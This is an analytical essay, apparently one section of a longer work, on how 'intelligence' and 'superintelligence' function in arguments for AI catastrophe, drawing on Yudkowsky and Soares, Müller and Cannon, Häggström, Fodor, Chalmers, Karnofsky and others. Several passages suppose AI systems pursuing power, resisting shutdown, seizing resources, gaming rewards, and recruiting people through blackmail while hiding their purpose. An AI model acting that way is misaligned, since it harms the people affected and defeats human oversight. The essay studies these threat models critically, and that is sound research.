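These examples show that prediction doesn't guarantee steering, and Yudkowsky and Soares also treat the two as separate abilities. They use the stock market as an example of a predictor and the chess program Stockfish as an example of a system that steers. Only their definition of superintelligence clearly requires both. An AI that predicted everything brilliantly but couldn't plan a holiday wouldn't qualify. Anyone who expects developers to build only predictors should therefore reject premise 1, that someone will build a superintelligence.

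Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman prediction would require steering. To predict the physical world, a system may have to work out new physics, design an experiment, and change its plans when it finds the apparatus needs stronger magnets. They even count choosing what to think about next as steering.

Reason's reviewer answers that this only means systems unable to act can't make certain predictions. A weather model that could run experiments would forecast better but still couldn't control the weather. That is true, and a mathematician choosing her next thought in an armchair isn't steering the world either. But developers who want the best predictions would have a reason to build AI that plans and acts, though less of one if human staff could run the experiments for it. So the dispute is about what developers will build, and a definition can't settle that.

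The reviewer also offers markets as a counterexample. They predict scarcity, steer resources toward valuable uses, and grow out of countless decisions without anyone fully understanding them, yet they have made people richer instead of killing them. The example undermines the reviewer's charge of tautology. If markets are intelligent by the book's definition and aren't dangerous, then danger can't be part of that definition. Markets are also weak evidence about superintelligence, because they are far from outperforming humans at almost everything and depend on people to buy and sell.

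### Skill, lasting goals and success

Step 3 of the accusation seems plausible partly because "steering" can mean several things. A driver can illustrate them.

| What "steers well" might mean | Example | What it would add to the risk argument |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions well when given a goal | A taxi driver finds a good route to wherever the passenger wants to go | Some of the skill that premise 2 needs, but no victory and no harmful goal |
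| Has lasting goals of its own | A driver heads for the coast whatever the passenger asks | Part of premise 3, since the goals might still be harmless |
| Succeeds in the world | A driver always arrives, even if the police have closed every road | Premise 2, because no resistance would be enough |

If steering only means skill, the reviewer's charge fails. Yudkowsky and Soares support this reading when they point out that people can learn to drive regardless of where they hope to go. Their description of Stockfish also supports it. They say it forces the game toward checkmate whatever its human opponent tries, "short of turning Stockfish off". Stockfish is one of the best in the world at steering chess games, but it does nothing to stop anyone from turning it off.

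It is less clear whether the definition assumes lasting goals. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that building AI able to do sufficiently impressive things "will tend to cause" it to want things. The word "tend" makes this a prediction. But by "want" they mean only that an AI behaves as though it wants something, by reliably steering toward certain outcomes and adapting to obstacles. If that is all wanting means, an AI that steers reliably wants things almost by definition.

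*The Road to Wanting* develops the claim through examples, starting with a thermostat, which keeps a house between two temperatures but never stops heating if its thermometer sticks. Yudkowsky and Soares then describe a digger wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow and inspects the burrow before bringing the cricket inside. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He reported repeating this forty times. A wasp from another colony stopped repeating the inspection after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. Beavers probably do better still, since their brains can hold a general aim such as stopping a leak. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that evolution kept producing animals that seem to want things because pursuing an outcome flexibly works better than following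 a fixed routine.

This is good evidence that flexible behaviour is useful, but weaker evidence that a skilled AI would cling to a goal. Beavers didn't evolve to take tasks from others, whereas developers train AI to take its task from each new user. A thermostat steers the temperature but doesn't resist being reset. For AI to be dangerous in the way the book describes, it would have to keep pursuing its goal when people tried to change that goal or switch the AI off. An AI that learns to overcome more kinds of obstacle might come to treat people as obstacles too, but this doesn't follow from defining intelligence as steering.

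The book doesn't treat the danger as true by definition either. According to *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in one chapter that superintelligent machines would pursue ends, and in the next that those ends would not be what anyone intended. In two more chapters, they argue that the machines would do better by taking resources people need to survive, and that they would be able to do so. These four chapters would be unnecessary if "intelligence" already included all this. Levinstein and Rushing (2023) avoid the confusion more simply in *Robustness and Resource Control*. The first premise of their version of the risk argument is that people can build AI systems that are smarter than humans "and that have goals", which makes goals an explicit extra condition.

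The reviewer has a better case if steering means success. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach whatever destination it steers toward. They compare this to predicting that Stockfish will win without knowing its moves. But Stockfish starts each game with the same pieces as its opponent, while a new AI would start with fewer factories and soldiers than humanity. The prediction is true by definition if "smarter" means getting one's way regardless of the opposition, but if it means choosing better moves, the prediction also needs evidence about what the AI and its opponents have to work with.

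### Whether language models only predict

According to Reason's reviewer, language models are "prediction without steering", with no goals and no ability to act in the world. The reviewer knew that companies were building agents out of them, but thought that the parts added to the trained model to set goals, plan and act relied on traditional, interpretable software.

The agents of late 2026 do much more than predict the next word of a document. One has translated 500,000 lines of code. An agent doing this kind of work writes some code, runs it, reads the errors and tries something else. The language model chooses most of the commands, and ordinary software passes them to the computer and returns the results. Developers also train models for such work by rewarding them when they complete tasks, so training now produces much of the planner too.

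Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes AI that works on its own for days or weeks, as a smart employee would, and controls laboratory equipment or robots through a computer. Today's agents do some of this, though they are weak at long-term planning.

So the reviewer's claim is out of date if steering means skill, but it may still be partly right about lasting goals. An agent that spends a week translating code and then starts on someone's tax return has pursued two goals persistently, but neither was its own. To find out whether it has lasting goals of its own, researchers would have to test whether it pursues the same aim across unrelated tasks, especially when its instructions conflict with that aim.

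### Patel's Stalin problem

Patel's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals invites the success reading. By that definition, Stalin would be the most intelligent person ever. In May 2026, Patel used this absurd result to argue that people misunderstand where power comes from.

Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because their designers isolate and reward strategic reasoning. Outside games, power depends more on the authority and trust needed to get many people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because the American government gives him authority and hundreds of millions of people consider that government legitimate. If intelligence means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it, and Patel suspects that extreme power may be more closely correlated with height.

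Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Citing Garett Jones, he points out that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and they helped it build an empire. (A correlation between countries doesn't prove that intelligence caused their success, since rich countries can also afford better schools and healthcare.) He therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

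He claims only that training AI to be good at valuable tasks such as coding isn't strongly correlated with making it powerful. He doesn't deny that AI could seek power, or that a digital mind could have Trump's skills and drives.

### Comparing people with the same resources

Hanson raised the same problem 18 years earlier, in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He asked how this measure differed from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader suggested that wealth is just a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys an iPhone benefits from the engineers' intelligence without having to design a phone. By the same reasoning, Stalin's power would count as a large amount of outsourced intelligence.

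Yudkowsky's solution was to account for the resources a system uses. In *Optimization*, he had suggested dividing its power by those resources. Hanson objected that simple division made little sense, and Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) conceded that it was crude. His definition really gave an ordering, in which one system is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. He used it to explain why evolution is less intelligent than human engineers, even though they can't build a butterfly. Evolution had 3.85 billion years and an astronomical number of experiments, and he thought engineers with the same resources would produce something overwhelmingly better.

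The same method removes most of the absurdity from Patel's example. If we put Stalin and Trevithick in a strange town, each with £100 and no friends, and gave them a hundred different tasks, Stalin could no longer order physicists to build him an atomic bomb. He might do very well at taking over the town council, but Trevithick would be much better at pumping water out of a mine. Neither would look like the most intelligent person who ever lived. We could also reduce the effect of luck by repeating the experiment in many towns, whereas Stalin's actual career happened only once.

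Some of the problem remains, because Stalin had to win control of the Soviet Union. He was a cobbler's son who outmanoeuvred better-known rivals, which took skill as well as luck. The book's definition counts that skill as part of intelligence, because winning allies and removing rivals are steering problems. A reader who finds this odd probably uses "intelligence" to mean something narrower, such as ability in science.

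It is also hard to decide what counts as a resource. A burglar who knows the combination of a safe will open it faster than a brilliant locksmith who doesn't, so a fair test has to give both the same information. A trustworthy face or a reputation for keeping promises is harder to classify. If the tester equalises everything that helps people win cooperation, the test no longer measures political skill, but if the tester equalises only money, people score higher for being born good-looking.

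Holding resources fixed also weakens the risk argument. If "more intelligent" means "does better with the same resources", it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would defeat opponents who have far more of them. Suppose an AI uses every resource ten times as effectively as humanity does but starts with a thousandth as much. If results are proportional to both effectiveness and resources, it can achieve only a hundredth of what humanity can. The AI might gain resources quickly, but that would need evidence, which makes Premise 2 a factual claim again.

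### Many copies of one AI

One of the first people to reply to Patel accepted his point about groups but thought it made AI more worrying. A single human on the savannah isn't very powerful, but a large enough group is, and a single AI can become a group by copying itself. The copies can share memories and communicate more easily with each other than with people. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum version of Patel's post imagined thousands of nearly identical copies that combined a great physicist's understanding with Trump's feel for people, and cooperated in ways nobody could prevent.

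The numbers could be much larger with AI. Amodei expects that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If each copy thought as well as a person, a million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a day as ten million people. Britain took generations to produce its many engineers like Trevithick, but a company with enough chips could make a million copies of an AI engineer almost at once.

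This answers Patel's contrast between one clever mind and a cooperating society, but it doesn't show that the copies would cooperate against people. Copies of one model can work for opposite sides in a lawsuit. To act as a single power, they would need a common goal that overrode their separate instructions, which brings back the question of lasting goals. They would also need people's trust, unless they could achieve that goal without legal authority.

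The copies are another reason to distinguish intelligence from power. If a company doubles its chips and runs twice as many copies of the same model, it has more power. In Yudkowsky's ordering, the model hasn't become more intelligent, because it does no better with the same resources.

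## Changing the meaning of intelligence between premises

A careful definition of intelligence helps an argument only if the writer uses it in every premise. Müller and Cannon doubt that anyone can do this in the usual argument for AI risk. In their version, that argument has two premises. The first is the singularity claim, that people can realistically expect superintelligent AI and couldn't control it. The second is the orthogonality thesis.

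### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon take "intelligence" in the singularity claim to mean **general intelligence**, a greater amount of what people have and can use to ask whether their goals are worth pursuing. In the orthogonality thesis, it means **instrumental intelligence**, the ability to find good means to whatever goal one already has. Bostrom used the word roughly this way when he introduced the thesis in 2012. Combining the two premises would then be the same mistake as multiplying probabilities that rest on different definitions.

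One might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then be true only of the instrumental part. That part can serve any goal equally well, but a generally intelligent agent may still care which goal it pursues.

A valid argument must use "intelligence" in the same sense throughout, so Müller and Cannon try each sense in turn. They first suppose that both premises are about general intelligence. Someone whose parents had taught them to devote their life to counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and abandon it, so an AI that far surpasses people should be able to do the same. A defender of the orthogonality thesis would have to say that such an AI couldn't or wouldn't reflect on its goals, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the revision. Müller and Cannon object that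 people sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

### Why a superhuman Go program is no threat

Both premises could instead be about instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo already finds better means to its goal than any human player, yet nobody fears that it will wipe out humanity. Müller and Cannon ask what would have to change for such a system to pose that risk.

Müller and Cannon discuss an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess computer has the goal of playing as well as possible. It works out that it would play better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and no humans in the way. To work this out, the computer has to look beyond the chessboard, which they call widening the frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and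 may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. In their view, a machine that can think like the general has general intelligence, so it should also be able to ask whether winning at chess matters.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary program, "AlphaGo+++". The risk argument requires it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it apparently can't realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than Go. They find this distinction arbitrary.

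The real AlphaGo is harmless because its only information is the position of the stones and all it can do is choose a move. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence requires success in a wide range of environments, so AlphaGo has little intelligence even in the instrumental sense. To make it dangerous, a developer would have to give it knowledge of the world and ways to act in it, but wouldn't have to make it question the value of winning.

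The example of the general also supports less than Müller and Cannon need. She gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war. She has dropped an **instrumental goal**, one pursued for the sake of something else, but kept her **final goal**, one pursued for its own sake. An AI could repeatedly widen the frame in this way without questioning its final goal.

### Being able to change a goal and being moved to

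Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since people can, and sometimes would. He also accepts that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, because in AI theory a goal is what a system acts to achieve. But he thinks it would rarely or never change its final goals.

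Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible considers adopting the goal of protecting ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its current goal. People sometimes reason like this too. Most parents could probably train themselves to care less about their children, and would have more free time if they did. They don't try, because they judge the plan by how much they care now.

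Häggström describes an exception. A stronger AI captures the paperclip maker and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip the stronger AI finds, unless the paperclip maker rewrites its own goal. If it complies, the stronger AI will create and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip maker agrees because this will get it the most paperclips, so even here it adopts the new goal to serve the old one.

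Häggström then distinguishes two things that Müller and Cannon might mean when they call a thought "accessible" to an AI. They might mean that the AI can consider whether killing everyone is bad, or that it can also conclude that it is. He thinks a superintelligence could consider anything that people can. If "bad" means "reducing the total of pleasure minus suffering", it could also conclude that killing everyone is bad and still not care.

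Müller and Cannon seem to have read the orthogonality thesis more strongly than its defenders do. In an online exchange with readers, they said they take it to imply that an AI can't even consider whether a world with more pleasure is better than one with more pain. A reader replied that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it.

Another reader offered a thought experiment in which you learn that everyone you love is in a secret prison, that the people around you are unconscious characters in a simulation, and that the captors will free the prisoners only if white wins a certain game of Go. You would bribe or kill simulated people to help white win, and appeals to honourable play wouldn't stop you. This shows that an intelligent person can pursue a strange goal single-mindedly. But your motive would be ordinary concern for other people, so the story can't show that a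 mind without such concern would keep its goal after reflection.

Häggström's own argument has a similar gap. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maker couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it changed its goal for that reason, making paperclips had never been its final goal. He later admitted "a bit of circularity" in this answer, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of this kind. To avoid the circularity, researchers would have to first identify an AI's final goal, perhaps from its choices across many unrelated tasks, and then see whether moral arguments changed it.

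### Whether moral knowledge would be enough

Häggström says three philosophical claims would together defeat his argument: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Even a moral superintelligence might not spare humanity. In an example Häggström cites from Bostrom, the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible, so the AI might have to replace human brains with matter that produces pleasure more efficiently.

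Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) examines whether knowing what is right leads to doing it. Many philosophers accept moral internalism, which is, in its strong form, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 65% accepted or leaned towards the existence of objective moral truths.

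But internalists usually don't deny that someone could write excellent papers on ethics and have no wish to be good. They deny only that this person makes genuine moral judgements. If an AI said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalism would imply only that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong. As Dung remarks, this is not comforting. Internalism restricts what counts as a moral judgement, so it doesn't rule out a dangerous AI that makes no moral judgements.

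Dung also draws evidence from reinforcement learning, in which developers choose a reward and the AI learns to collect it. Programs have learned to collect points in video games by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing as intended. Their skill didn't lead them to a more sensible goal. Dung leaves open whether developers could train an AI to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks with almost any reward. If they couldn't, having those skills would place some limits on an AI's goals.

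*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defends such a limit. It calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because intelligence and values developed together in living things, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a reason to think a mind can't learn without valuing something. But a tapeworm's needs don't include the welfare of its host, so the values that make learning possible may not include human welfare.

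The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may be so closely connected that highly capable AI would tend to acquire both abilities. Dung points out that this is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. But if Railton is right, premise 3 of the risk argument is less likely to be true, because most superintelligences would have acceptable goals.

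### One meaning for both premises

A single definition can replace the two that Müller and Cannon found. In this definition, "intelligence" means skill at achieving one's final goals in a wide range of environments, using any kind of thinking that helps, including reflection on those goals.

Under this definition, the orthogonality thesis is plausible. If two AI systems are equally skilled, but one wants paperclips and the other wants forests, both can write the same essay on ethics, predict what a kind person would do, and abandon plans that don't serve their final goals. These tasks require the same abilities in both systems, so we can't tell from their skill which one wants forests. Someone could still argue that reflection would eventually lead both to the same final goal, but that is a claim about minds and can't follow from the definition.

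The singularity claim is no weaker than before, since an AI with enough of this skill would be good at strategy and persuasion. Whether it would escape human control still depends on its resources and how people resisted. Some readers also told Müller and Cannon that most people who fear AI claim only that it *could* escape control. Müller and Cannon accepted that this might change the structure of the argument.

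In the same exchange they offered a revised version. One premise is that there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals. The word "superintelligent" now describes one system with both properties, so the argument is valid if the word keeps that meaning. Müller and Cannon doubt that any AI could have both properties, but this is a doubt about the premise's truth, not the argument's validity.

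Their paper had considered a repair close to Häggström's and Dung's, in which an AI has moral insight without moral motivation. They worried that such an AI might have no motivation at all, and asked whether it would then be dangerous. But an AI without moral motivation can still have other goals, such as making paperclips.

### Fodor's three senses

While Müller and Cannon distinguish two kinds of intelligence, James Fodor, in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), found three in Bostrom's book:

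- **Human range** means being able to do nearly all the kinds of thinking that people do.
- **A single quantity** means an amount of general mental effectiveness, somewhat like IQ.
- **Planning skill** means being good at forecasting and at working out how to reach a goal.

Fodor argues that Bostrom needs a different sense of "intelligence" at each stage of his argument. Bostrom expects a fast takeoff, a rapid rise far beyond human level, because more intelligence would make intelligence grow faster. For this, intelligence must be a quantity that can grow. He also expects a superintelligence to have "superpowers" such as hacking, scientific research and manipulating people, which require a range of abilities like a human's. But an AI with that range could think deeply about ethics, and Fodor can't believe that it would care only about paperclips. He finds this easier to believe of an AI that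 has only planning skill.

His estimates, slightly reworded, are:

| Sense of intelligence | Fast takeoff | All the superpowers | Absurd goals | Goals that never change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human range | Very unlikely | Very likely | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| Single quantity | Likely | Very unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Planning skill | Unclear | Very unlikely | Likely | Likely |

Fodor offers these as rough personal judgements. If they are right, no single sense of "intelligence" makes all four outcomes likely, and Bostrom's argument seems strong only because the word's meaning changes between premises.

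The entries for goals assume that an AI able to reconsider a goal would be moved to change it. One commenter imagined a paperclip-making AI that answers moral dilemmas by simulating several clever people at high speed and reporting what they decide. It would give excellent moral advice without following it. Fodor replied that the simulated people would be separate agents, and that the AI would have trouble making them serve its goals. This is a fair objection to that design, but the commenters also gave the simpler example of people who have understood literature and moral philosophy deeply and still wanted terrible things.

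Fodor also conceded that an AI with human range might end up with goals opposed to human values, as long as those goals weren't absurdly narrow. That is enough for the risk argument. If an AI used all the sun's energy, people would freeze whether its goal was a respectable one, such as studying the universe, or a narrow one, such as making paperclips.

Another commenter challenged the entry for takeoff. Several skills can drive each other's growth even if no single quantity underlies them. For example, suppose that an AI's programming skill $p$ and chip-design skill $c$ each grow at a rate that depends on the other:

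$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 0.5\,c \qquad\qquad \frac{dc}{dt} = 0.5\,p$$

If both start at 1 and $t$ is in years, both will be about 1.6 after one year and about 148 after ten. Fodor accepted that this was possible but answered that Bostrom hadn't argued for it, and that skills might also hold each other back. Both points are fair, and it would take experiments to find out how dozens of skills affect each other.

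*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmark tests and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 79% in a set of leading models. So a single quantity seems to go with many skills, which counts against Fodor's estimate that an AI with more of that quantity would be very unlikely to have all the superpowers.

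The quantity doesn't cover everything, however. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found positive correlations between every pair of benchmarks it compared, but the correlation between writing code and answering hard general-knowledge questions was only 0.04. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one number per model predicts scores well but misses some specialisation, such as Claude models that were strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics. A common factor also doesn't prove that improving one skill improves the others, because developers may have used more computing power and better data to improve all of them at once.

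### The skills that self-improvement needs

An AI doesn't need a human's range of abilities to start an intelligence explosion. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that the only domains that matter for this purpose are those that help an AI increase its own intelligence. An AI that was hopeless at poetry and never thought about ethics could therefore improve itself rapidly, without the kind of reflection that Müller and Cannon expect of a general intelligence.

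Benthall examines Bostrom's model of the process:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is intelligence, $O$ is the effort put into increasing it, and $R$ is **recalcitrance**, or how hard the system is to improve. Suppose intelligence starts at 1 and effort always equals intelligence. If recalcitrance stays at 1, intelligence grows exponentially and reaches about 22,000 after ten units of time. But if recalcitrance also equals intelligence, because the easy improvements come first, intelligence grows by only 1 per unit of time and reaches 11. Both outcomes are consistent with the same definition of intelligence.

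Benthall then looks at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. He assumes an ideal reasoner that starts with some expectations and updates them as data come in. It can make its calculations more accurate until they are perfect, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently improve its starting expectations without data, and to get more data it has to interact with the outside world. He concludes that an AI can't easily become much better at prediction through self-modification alone, and that policy should focus on data and computing hardware.

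He rightly says this isn't a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion, since a limit may be far above human level. An AI might also use its existing skills to get more chips and data. But if the risk argument uses his narrower meaning, it also needs some connection between skills, because an AI that is brilliant at improving AI may still be bad at strategy or persuasion.

### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

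Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies that connection as an explicit premise. He first gave an argument for AI++ that assumes intelligence can be measured, then showed how to do without this assumption. The second version refers only to particular capacities, which he calls $G$ and $H$:

1. $G$ is self-amplifying. People can build a system with more $G$ than they have, and any increase in a system's $G$ brings at least a proportional increase in the amount of $G$ it can build into its successor.
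2. A large enough increase in $G$ will produce any given level of $H$, a capacity that people care about.
3. So, unless something stops these systems from using their capacities, both $G$ and $H$ will rise far beyond human levels.

For example, $G$ could be programming ability and $H$ some kind of reasoning. If the first machine has 1.1 times the programming ability of its human designers, it can build a machine with at least 1.1 times its own. After $n$ generations, programming ability is at least $1.1^n$ times the human level, so it exceeds 100 times that level by the 49th generation.

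Chalmers calls the things that could stop the process "defeaters", including disasters, shortages and a decision not to build the next machine. He avoids defining a defeater as anything that would prevent an explosion, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

He also shows that the premises can be weaker. $G$ and $H$ may amplify each other, as in the example of programming and chip design. A system with high $G$ needn't have high $H$ itself, as long as it can build another system that does. For instance, a joyless AI might be able to design happy ones.

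This version avoids Fodor's objection to takeoff because it doesn't need all mental skills to lie on one scale, and it doesn't switch between treating intelligence as a range of skills and as a quantity. But the proportional increase is a strong assumption. If the first generation improves by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, the total improvement will never exceed about 21%. Chalmers finds the assumption somewhat plausible because small differences between designers can make a huge difference to what they design. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he said that the success of his arguments might depend largely on this assumption and the structure of the space of possible intelligences. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on them.

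In the same reply, Chalmers includes a parody that a teacher suggested to him. The parody defines a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The reasoning copies Good's, but few people expect such an explosion. Chalmers notes that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the human brain may limit what they can learn. Anyone who finds Good's version more convincing must think that AI design differs from teaching in these respects.

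For the risk argument, $H$ also has to include the skills that would help an AI overpower humanity. Chalmers lists creating weapons and taking over the world among the capacities that people care about, and says it is a substantive question whether any given capacity rises with $G$. The benchmark results give some support for a link between programming and some other intellectual skills, but the correlation of 0.04 suggests that not every pair of skills rises together. Such benchmarks also don't measure whether a model could win a conflict.

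Chalmers's argument doesn't settle what the resulting AI would value. He isn't certain, but he is more sympathetic to David Hume's view that a perfectly rational being could have any values than to Immanuel Kant's view that reason favours some values over others. If Kant was right, an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers adds that developers could design an AI to keep its values separate from its reasoning, but that not every AI need work this way. The orthogonality thesis could therefore be true of possible AIs and still be a poor guide to the ones developers build.

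### Invalid arguments and missing premises

The version of the risk argument that Müller and Cannon attack is invalid if "intelligence" means general intelligence in one premise and instrumental intelligence in the other, because both premises could then be true and the conclusion false. But defenders can use one meaning throughout, as Häggström does. They then need the further premise that reflection wouldn't reliably give a superintelligence goals that are safe for people. Häggström and Dung offer good reasons to believe this premise, though not a proof.

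Fodor's charge of invalidity is stronger against the takeoff argument. An AI can be better than people at designing AI without its intelligence growing at a rate proportional to its current level, so inferring such growth from that ability is invalid without further premises. Chalmers's premises make the inference valid, but they need evidence that capacities amplify themselves and each other. Fodor's complaint about absurd goals identifies only a missing premise, the same one that Müller and Cannon's argument reveals.

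Even if intelligence means the same thing throughout the argument, the orthogonality thesis leaves open how likely harmful goals are. The version of the argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) therefore adds the claim that an AI would have reason to seek power whatever its final goals were, a form of instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defences of this claim don't establish a version strong enough for the risk argument. That objection doesn't depend on any word changing its meaning, so a better definition of intelligence couldn't answer it.

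## What has to be shown between capability and catastrophe

Whatever "superintelligence" means, the risk argument needs two factual claims. The first is that an AI far better than humans at cognitive tasks could overpower them (the step from capability to power). The second is that it would do so (the step from power to harm). Several writers have argued for these claims directly, and some of their arguments barely depend on the term "superintelligence".

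### Bostrom's superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom supported the first step with a list of six "cognitive superpowers" an AI might have: superhuman skill at improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology, and making money. An AI that was superhuman only at improving its own intelligence could use that skill to gain the other five. It might then obtain a **decisive strategic advantage**, his term for a lead large enough that nobody could stop its holder.

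Whether one AI could get so far ahead depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI's abilities double every two years, the leader's AI is only about 19% more capable. If AI improves itself so quickly that its abilities double every week, they double 26 times in six months, and the leader's AI is about 67 million times more capable. These figures assume that capability can be measured on a numerical scale, which is doubtful. Fodor's and Benthall's doubts about a fast takeoff are therefore also reasons to doubt that a single AI would leave all its rivals far behind.

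Defenders of the step from capability to power often point out that the fate of chimpanzees now depends on humans because of human intelligence, not strength. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls this argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. A single human without tools or education might also do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Humans gained control over other species through large groups and technology accumulated over generations, so an AI might need something similar.

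### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a developer who had just trained a human-level AI would already have enough chips to run, by Karnofsky's rough estimate, several hundred million copies for about a year.

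The number of copies that could run depends heavily on how much computation the training takes. Suppose one copy needs 10¹⁵ operations per second to think at human speed, or about 3 × 10²² in a year. If training took 10³¹ operations, the same amount of computation would run about 300 million copies for a year. If a better method cut training to 10²⁸ operations, that amount would run only about 300,000 copies, no more than the workforce of one very large company. The copies could still earn money and buy more chips, but if their number doubled every six months, they would take about seven and a half years to reach ten billion, which would give people time to notice.

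In *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) call this route to power "supernumerosity". They add that the copies would have to cooperate, which brings back the question of whether the copies would share a goal. They call Bostrom's route "supercapability" and point out that it doesn't require a unified general intelligence either, only great skill at tasks useful for gaining power.

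Karnofsky's argument is a problem for anyone who uses a capability definition to measure total risk. A million AI systems, each as clever as an ordinary engineer, might not count as a superintelligence under Bostrom's definition. A forecast that covered only superintelligence would then leave them out, even if together they could overpower humanity.

Both kinds of AI would also need someone or something to act for them in the physical world. Carlsmith lists ways an AI could get people to work for it, including wages, promises of power or health, moral or ideological appeals, and blackmail. Wages seem the easiest, since people already take jobs from employers they have never met. But an AI that relied on human workers would have to hide its purpose from them or find enough people who didn't mind.

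### What limits an intelligent AI

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives good reasons to expect less from intelligence. Economists ask how much an extra worker adds to a farm's harvest when the amount of land is fixed. Amodei suggested asking the same about intelligence, which also has diminishing returns when something else is scarce. For example, cells divide at their own speed, physicists may have to wait for a new particle accelerator, and the law requires clinical trials before a company can sell a drug.

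For example, suppose developing a drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of experiments and trials. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people would cut the total from ten years to slightly over eight. To do much better, it would have to change the experiments, perhaps by running more of them at once or predicting which ones were worth running. Amodei expected AI to do much of this. He thought it could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, so by his own account these limits would slow AI down but still leave it powerful.

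Some of his limits would also restrict helpful AI more than hostile AI. Clinical trials delay a medicine, but someone who wants to release a disease doesn't need a regulator's approval. Laws and institutions would constrain a hostile AI only if people enforced them against it. The speed at which cells divide would slow both kinds of AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about experiments in their book, and Kraus (2025) summarises their reply in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the website Lawfare. They argue that a superintelligence would extract all it could from existing data, use computer simulations, and design its technology with enough margin to work despite the remaining uncertainty. It would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus grants that this could save a lot of time, but doubts that it would make microscopic self-replicating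 factories easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately better than people. Nobody has shown how much an ideal scientist could learn from existing data, so neither side can be confident.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more basic objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Like Patel, they distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have hardly changed in the past few thousand years, but better technology has made people far more powerful. They count AI as part of that technology. They would try to stop AI from turning its capability into power by giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it and installing ways to cut it off.

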